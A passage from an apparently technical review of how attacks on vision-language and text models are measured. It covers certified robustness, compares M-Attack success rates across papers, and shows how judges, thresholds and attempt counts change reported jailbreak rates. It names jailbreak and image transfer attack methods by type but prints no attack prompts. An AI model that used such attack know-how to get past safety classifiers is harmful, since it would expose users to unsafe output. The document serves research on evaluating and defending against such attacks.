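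Equal errors are a strong assumption, since several of the judges in the audits missed harmful answers far more often than they flagged harmless ones. If the oracle in the example caught half of the harmful answers and never flagged a harmless one, up to 4.8% of the answers could be harmful instead of 2.4%, and the radius would fall to 0.83.

Errors that fall mostly in one direction can even reverse the result. Suppose 60% of the noisy answers are harmful, and the oracle mislabels 40% of those as harmless but makes no other mistakes. It then labels 64% of all answers harmless, and enough samples would certify the picture as safe although most of the answers are harmful. The oracle's overall error rate is only 24%, well below the limit of one half.

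### What a certificate gains and loses

Scoring decisions gives a well-defined radius that has the same meaning for every attack. A tester can average the radius or report the share of prompts that exceed a chosen radius, much like robust accuracy. The tester doesn't need a success criterion for individual attacks, and a cleverer attack can't lower the figure later.

In exchange, the tester has to fix the classes in advance and trust the oracle that assigns them. With the classes "harmful" and "harmless", a model that refuses everything gets the best possible score, and the certificate doesn't cover attacks that turn a correct description into a false one. Grouping answers by meaning would cover descriptions, but the groups would then depend on which answers come first, and the theorem requires the same classes for the original picture and every altered one. For example, "An animal outdoors"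 might join a group that began with "A dog on grass", or start its own.

The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed system, which runs the model many times and takes a vote, not to any single answer about a picture. Near the edge of the certified radius, almost half of the model's answers to noisy inputs could be harmful without violating the guarantee.

A model that already outputs a class needs no oracle. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) certified LLaVA-Guard, a safety classifier for images with text, against attackers who alter the image and add words to the prompt. On 100 selected examples, the average image radius was 3.76 when the attacker could add one token (a word or word fragment), compared with 3.99 when the text was fixed.

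These radii look large partly because of the decision rule. The smoothed classifier raises an alarm when the probability of an "unsafe" label exceeds a threshold $\tau$ of 0.0046%, about one noisy copy in 22,000, and the formula becomes

$$R=\sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\Phi^{-1}(\tau)\big)$$

At σ = 1.0, the larger of the two main noise levels, the threshold alone adds 3.9 to the radius. A low threshold makes alarms hard to suppress but can produce more false alarms, so the radius needs to be reported with the classifier's accuracy on safe inputs. Certifying one example took about 500 seconds with 10,000 samples.

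Certificates for whole answers remain rare. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that current guarantees mostly suit single components, such as the image encoder, and that text generation and instruction-following are still difficult to certify.

### From an ℓ2 radius to a per-pixel budget

The certificate limits the ℓ2 norm of the whole change, whereas most attack studies limit the change to each pixel. According to Cohen and colleagues, a radius of 1.0 would allow an attacker to change one pixel by 255 brightness levels, 100 pixels by 25 or 1,000 pixels by 8. A per-pixel budget of 8/255 allows a change of up to 8 levels in every pixel at once.

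An image with $d$ colour values has a guaranteed per-pixel budget of $R/\sqrt{d}$, which is tiny for the same reason that the safe distance in the Retention Score is. For a 224 × 224 colour image, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388, so the radius of 0.99 in the example gives a budget of 0.65/255.

Covering 8/255 would require a radius of about 12.2. Even if the model assigned all 10,000 noisy copies to the same class, reaching that radius would take noise with a standard deviation of 3.8. That is nearly four times the full range from black to white, and no model could recognise anything in the copies.

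Other kinds of noise don't solve the problem. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine et al., 2020) proves that for a wide class of noise distributions, the largest certifiable per-pixel budget shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$, as it does for Gaussian noise. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick et al., 2020) derives a similar limit for any noise distribution whose guarantee must hold for every possible classifier. A useful certificate at 8/255 would therefore probably need a proof that uses the structure of the particular network.

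## Comparing published figures across studies

Few papers on attacks use the same model, budget, threshold and judge, so their success rates usually measure different things. M-Attack is a good test of how much this matters, because later papers reran it as a baseline with much the same settings. These papers altered photographs from the same 2017 competition, ran 300 steps on the same three CLIP encoders with a budget of 16/255, and took their targets from COCO.

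### M-Attack in four papers

The table gives figures for M-Attack from the paper that introduced it and from three that tried to improve on it. Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, propose SAGA, which concentrates the changes on the regions with the highest attention weights in an open model. Huang, Luo and colleagues, in *Text-Guided Gradient Refinement*, propose TGGR, which targets a sentence and a generated picture of it at the same time. Yuan and colleagues propose FRA-Attack. In all four papers, an attack succeeds only if its rating is above the threshold, so a rating equal to the threshold counts as a failure.

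| Assistant | Threshold | Study | Judge | Pictures | M-Attack's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.3 | Li and colleagues | GPTScore | 100 | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 0.3 | Li and colleagues | GPTScore | 1,000 | 86.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.3 | Huang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 200 (stated) | 82% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.3 | Li and colleagues | GPTScore | 1,000 | 76.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.3 | Huang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 200 (stated) | 80% |
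| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | Kwak and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b | 1,000 | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | Yuan and colleagues | GPT-4o | 1,000 | 80.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | Kwak and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b | 1,000 | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | Yuan and colleagues | GPT-4o | 1,000 | 42.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7 | Kwak and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b | 1,000 | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7 | Yuan and colleagues | GPT-4o | 1,000 | 24.2% |

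The 82% on GPT-4o is well below the original 95%, but it was probably measured on only 50 pictures. Huang and colleagues state that they used 200, yet every success rate they report is a multiple of 2%, which always happens with 50 pictures but would be a remarkable coincidence with 200. With 50 pictures, the 95% Wilson interval around 82% runs from 69% to 90%, which includes the 86.8% that Li and colleagues measured on 1,000.

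TGGR's success rate on GPT-4o was 96%. If the test used 50 pictures, TGGR's 14-point lead over M-Attack is a difference of seven pictures, and its 4-point lead over a simpler way of combining the sentence and the picture is a difference of two.

The scoring also favoured TGGR. M-Attack aimed at the generated picture, while the judge compared the assistant's description with the original sentence. In one example, the sentence was about a luggage cart, but M-Attack led the assistant to mention a distorted cityscape from the background of the generated picture. This is a failure for an attacker who wants a particular sentence, but M-Attack is meant to reproduce a picture.

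The two papers' results differ far more for AdvDiffVLM, an older attack. On GPT-4o at a threshold of 0.3, Li and colleagues measured a success rate of 2%, while Huang and colleagues, who ran the attack without a perturbation budget, measured 58%. The missing budget may not explain the gap, because Li and colleagues' version also exceeded 16/255. Its root-mean-square change was 0.095 of the brightness range, and that budget allows at most 0.063. Different scoring is also an unlikely explanation, since it should have affected the other attacks, and AnyAttack succeeded 42% of the time in both papers. The teams probably ran AdvDiffVLM with different settings.

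### The same assistant and the same threshold

At a threshold of 0.5, M-Attack's success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash was 36% in one study and 42.9% in the other. The 95% interval around this 6.9-point gap is about 3 to 11 points, so the choice of pictures alone probably doesn't explain it. The gap is also larger than the usual two- or three-point variation between runs.

The gap is 27 points at a threshold of 0.3 but only one point at 0.7, so the two studies report similar rates of close matches for M-Attack but different rates of loose ones. Yuan and colleagues rated 38% of the descriptions above 0.3 but no higher than 0.5, compared with 18% for Kwak and colleagues. A weaker version of the attack should have produced fewer close matches too, so the gap is more likely to come from the scoring.

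The scoring differed in at least two ways. Yuan and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge and Gemini's own description of the target as the reference text. Kwak and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open model from OpenAI, as the judge and a caption by Qwen3-VL-8B as the reference text. In the examples they print, the assistant is also limited to 25 words, which leaves fewer details to match. Their judge wasn't simply stricter, because it gave AnyAttack's results on Gemini a higher average rating (0.10) than GPT-4o did in the other study (0.043).

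The optimiser may also contribute. Yuan and colleagues ran the attacks with momentum, which carries over part of the direction of earlier steps. Standard M-Attack does not use it. When Li and colleagues added momentum to M-Attack, its success rate rose from 78% to 91% on Gemini 2.0 but fell from 29% to 20% on Claude 3.5. Two papers can therefore run "M-Attack" with the same budget and number of steps, but with attacks of different strength. Such choices may partly explain why its reported success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a threshold of 0.3 is 77% in one study and 9% in another.

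To separate these causes, someone could have both judges rate both sets of descriptions against both kinds of reference. This would need no new attacks or queries to Gemini if the teams saved the descriptions.

Comparisons between attacks within one paper avoid many of these problems, but their results don't always hold in other papers. *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025) introduced FOA-Attack and reported that it beat M-Attack by 6 to 13 points on five closed models at a threshold of 0.3. Yuan and colleagues found a lead of 2 to 8 points on six commercial assistants at the same threshold. Kwak and colleagues found a lead of 1 point on both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 Fast. Some of this variation may be real, because the studies tested different assistants. But researchers also tend to know how to get the best results from their own method,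 and may put less effort into tuning a baseline.

### Changing the protocol on purpose

Results differ between papers for many reasons at once. In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues deliberately varied parts of the protocol. They ran eight jailbreak methods on three open text models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B) with the same 50 harmful requests, so each method had 150 combinations of model and request.

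They first varied the evaluation. The three evaluators were keyword matching, a trained classifier that scored the risk of one selected answer, and Qwen3-30B with the StrongREJECT instructions. These are the results for four of the methods:

| Method | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR (repeated rewriting by another model) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
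| DeepInception (nested fictional scenes) | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| PAP (persuasive wording) | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight methods | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation ranked first of the eight under keyword matching and the classifier, and last under Qwen3-30B. The researchers read the 50 selected answers from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping. The classifier was stricter than Qwen3-30B on fictional scenes and far more lenient on translations, so no single conversion factor would turn one set of rates into the other.

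PAP's first place with Qwen3-30B as the evaluator calls for some caution, because the same model also generated the persuasive requests. Nobody has checked Qwen3-30B's accuracy on these answers against independent human labels.

The second experiment changed the number of attempts on Vicuna, with Qwen3-30B as the judge. In the main test, DeepInception got one answer per request and succeeded 32% of the time, while a rewriting attack ran five searches of up to five rounds and succeeded 64% of the time. DeepInception's success rate rose to 66% with five answers per request, and rewriting's fell to 16% with a single search, so rewriting went from leading by 32 points to trailing by 50. The number of answers explains only part of this reversal, because the two methods still didn't use equal computation and cutting the number of searches also removed four starting points.

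In the third experiment, Llama 2 answered each plain request from the baseline test 100 times. With a single answer per request, the success rate had been 0% under all three evaluators. With 100 answers, it was 50% under Qwen3-30B, 80% under the classifier and 100% under keyword matching, while an informal reading of the answers gave about 42%. Nguyen and colleagues present this as evidence about the model's settings, but the main test used the same temperature, so the main change was the number of answers.

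The models ranked in the same order under all three evaluators, with Vicuna the most vulnerable and Llama 2 the least when averaged over the eight attacks. Yuan and colleagues found the reverse with images, where the order of the attacks was fairly stable across thresholds and the order of the models was not. The two results are compatible because the studies compared different attacks and models. In the text study, the jailbreak methods produce very different kinds of answer, which evaluators treat differently, and the three models are far apart in robustness. In the image study, M-Attack and its successors are closely related and fail in similar ways, and attacks succeeded at similar rates on many of the assistants tested.

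The experiments used small models that accept only text. The researchers didn't repeat the complete runs, so they claim no statistical significance, but a change from 96.0% to 2.7% on 150 cases is far too large to be sampling error.

### The causes in order of size

The next table ranks ten sources of variation by the size of a measured change. Each row comes from one experiment or one comparison of similar experiments.

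| Source of variation | Comparison | Success rates | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success criterion | Translated requests: no refusal phrase, or useful help (Nguyen and colleagues) | 96.0%, 2.7% | 93 |
| Similarity threshold | M-Attack on GPT-4o: 0.3 or 0.9 (Li and colleagues) | 86.8%, 5.6% | 81 |
| Attack strength | Exact-string attack on OpenFlamingo: 5,000 or 100 steps (Schlarmann and Hein) | 83%, 12% | 71 |
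| Perturbation budget | M-Attack on GPT-4o: 16/255 or 4/255 (Li and colleagues) | 95%, 26% | 69 |
| Judge | Same text answers: HarmBench classifier or a small prompted model (Gao) | 52.9%, 3.0% | 50 |
| Aggregation | Plain requests to Llama 2: best of 100 answers or one answer (Nguyen and colleagues) | 50%, 0% | 50 |
| Denominator | Forgeries GPT-4V missed before the attack: counted as successes or left out (Qian) | about 33%, 14.6% | 18 |
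| Model version | M-Attack: Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 3 Flash (Yuan and colleagues) | 42.9%, 26.8% | 16 |
| Sample size | M-Attack on GPT-4o: 100 or 1,000 pictures (Li and colleagues) | 95%, 86.8% | 8 |
| Prompt wording | Four requests for a description from GPT-5 (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy) | 93%, 90% | 3 |

The order is rough, because each difference depends on how far apart the two settings are. Moving the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 is an extreme change. Moving it from 0.3 to 0.5, the two most common values, lowers M-Attack's success rate on commercial assistants by about 14 to 40 points, depending on the assistant and the study. Most transfer-attack studies use a budget of 16/255, so the budget matters less in comparing them than its rank suggests. When the budgets do differ, the effect is large. FRA-Attack's average success rate on three assistants was 4% at 4/255, 28.3% at 8/255, 60%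 at 16/255 and 80% at 32/255.

Attack strength is easy to overlook because papers tend to describe it in an appendix. FRA-Attack averaged 60% with momentum and 300 steps. Removing momentum lowered the average to 38%, and using 50 steps lowered it to 29%, while using 500 raised it only to 62.3%. Levelling off like this is useful evidence that an attack has had enough steps, although a better method might still do more damage.

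Most of the ten sources of difference change what is being measured: the criterion, the threshold, the budget, the aggregation rule, the denominator, the prompt and the model version. For example, a success rate for "the same topic" at 16/255 and one for "the same meaning" at 8/255 can both be accurate, and a larger sample won't make them agree. Readers can't correct for such differences unless the researchers publish results at several settings or release the underlying answers.

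The judge and the sample size add error to the reported result. Attack strength can be either part of the question or a source of error, depending on the claim. It is part of the question when a study measures how well M-Attack works with 300 steps, but a weak attack is a source of error when the conclusion is that a model is robust.

One measurement choice can change how much another matters, so their effects can't simply be added together. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the difference between the two scoring procedures was large at a lenient threshold and negligible at a strict one.

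### Reporting lists, released answers and common tests

Nguyen and colleagues propose a detailed list of what papers should record. It covers the definition of success, the choice of requests, the number of attempts, the version and instructions of the judge, and a baseline in which the plain request gets as many attempts as the attack. Image attacks need some additions:

- the perturbation budget, the encoders, the number of steps and the optimiser
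- the text with which the judge compares the answer, and who or what wrote it
- the success rate for unaltered pictures and for random noise of the same size
- the assistant's version, the interface and the date
- any resizing, compression or blurring before the model receives the picture.

Details as small as the strength of a blur can matter. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, M-Attack-V2 had a 13% success rate on Gemini 3 Flash after a slight blur, compared with 47.5% in the main test. When Kwak and colleagues blurred their pictures, M-Attack's success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash fell only from 36% to 32%. The two studies used different attacks and model versions, but their blurs may also have differed, and Kwak and colleagues don't report the strength of theirs.

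Readers could use a list like this to see when two rates aren't comparable, but not to convert one into the other. The list also depends on authors having kept the records, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their own study doesn't fully document which answers each evaluator received.

Released answers are more useful because other researchers can apply a new threshold, judge or aggregation rule to them and can also find mistakes. For example, Kwak and colleagues report that M-Attack succeeded on GPT-5 mini 35% of the time at a threshold of 0.5 but 24% at 0.3. One set of ratings cannot produce both figures, since every rating above 0.5 is also above 0.3. The individual ratings would show which figure is wrong.

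Researchers can't tell from the answers alone what would have happened with a larger budget or a newer model. To find out, they need the altered pictures, which Li and colleagues have released along with their code. Pictures that fool commercial assistants and detailed harmful answers from jailbreak tests carry some risk of misuse, but giving researchers controlled access would preserve most of the benefit of releasing them.

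Common tests remove differences between studies in advance. Transfer attacks already have an informal one, with shared photographs, encoders, budget and number of steps. There is still a 27-point gap on Gemini 2.5 Flash because the test doesn't specify the judge or the reference text. Adding them would take little work. An open judge with fixed weights would be better than a commercial one, as long as people have checked it on answers from several attacks.

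RobustBench is the obvious template for a public leaderboard, but its rules are harder to apply to free text. When an outsider submits a stronger attack on a classifier, anyone can confirm that the altered picture gets the wrong label. With free text, an outsider could lower a model's score by searching for answers that the judge misreads. People would therefore have to check samples of both the claimed successes and the failures, since the AI Security Leaderboard's judges missed almost a quarter of the real jailbreaks. A leaderboard can rerun an open model years later, but it can't rerun a commercial assistant that the provider has withdrawn, so that assistant's result remains only as a historical record.

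### One metric or several

The main argument for a single standard metric is that it takes choices away from authors. On the three models for which Kwak and colleagues report consistent figures, SAGA succeeded about 1.2 times as often as M-Attack at a threshold of 0.3 and 1.5 times as often at 0.8. Authors who choose the threshold after seeing the results can therefore make their improvement look larger. Even an imperfect fixed metric also lets readers track progress over several years, because its faults stay roughly constant. AutoAttack has played this role for classifiers.

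The argument against using one metric for every attack is that attackers want different things, so a metric that suits one case will misjudge another. Any wrong description of a road sign is dangerous, so an untargeted criterion fits. An attack meant to make an assistant display a particular link needs a targeted criterion. Success rates under the two criteria can differ enormously, as they did in VisInject. Jailbreaks vary as well. Nguyen and colleagues point out that instructions for a harmful activity may have to be correct to do harm, whereas a threatening message can do harm simply by existing.

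They also argue that a single number mixes up how far the model complied, how serious the harm would be, what resources the attack required and how much the result depends on the settings. They would report these separately, with a curve of success against the number of attempts. The curve would distinguish a model that almost never fails from one that fails once in every hundred attempts, a difference that a test with one answer to each of 50 requests would probably miss.

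A standard metric that required every paper to use the same judge model would also give attack designers a strong reason to exploit that judge's mistakes, since they already use judge models to guide their searches. Replacing the judge regularly would limit this, but new results would not be comparable with older ones unless someone rescored the saved answers.

Standardising the procedure is easier to justify than standardising the final number. Researchers could agree on a separate test for each kind of attack, with fixed images, budgets, reference texts and judges, and publish success rates at every threshold and number of attempts. Image classification has no single robustness figure either. RobustBench keeps separate tables for different datasets and kinds of perturbation, without averaging them into one score.
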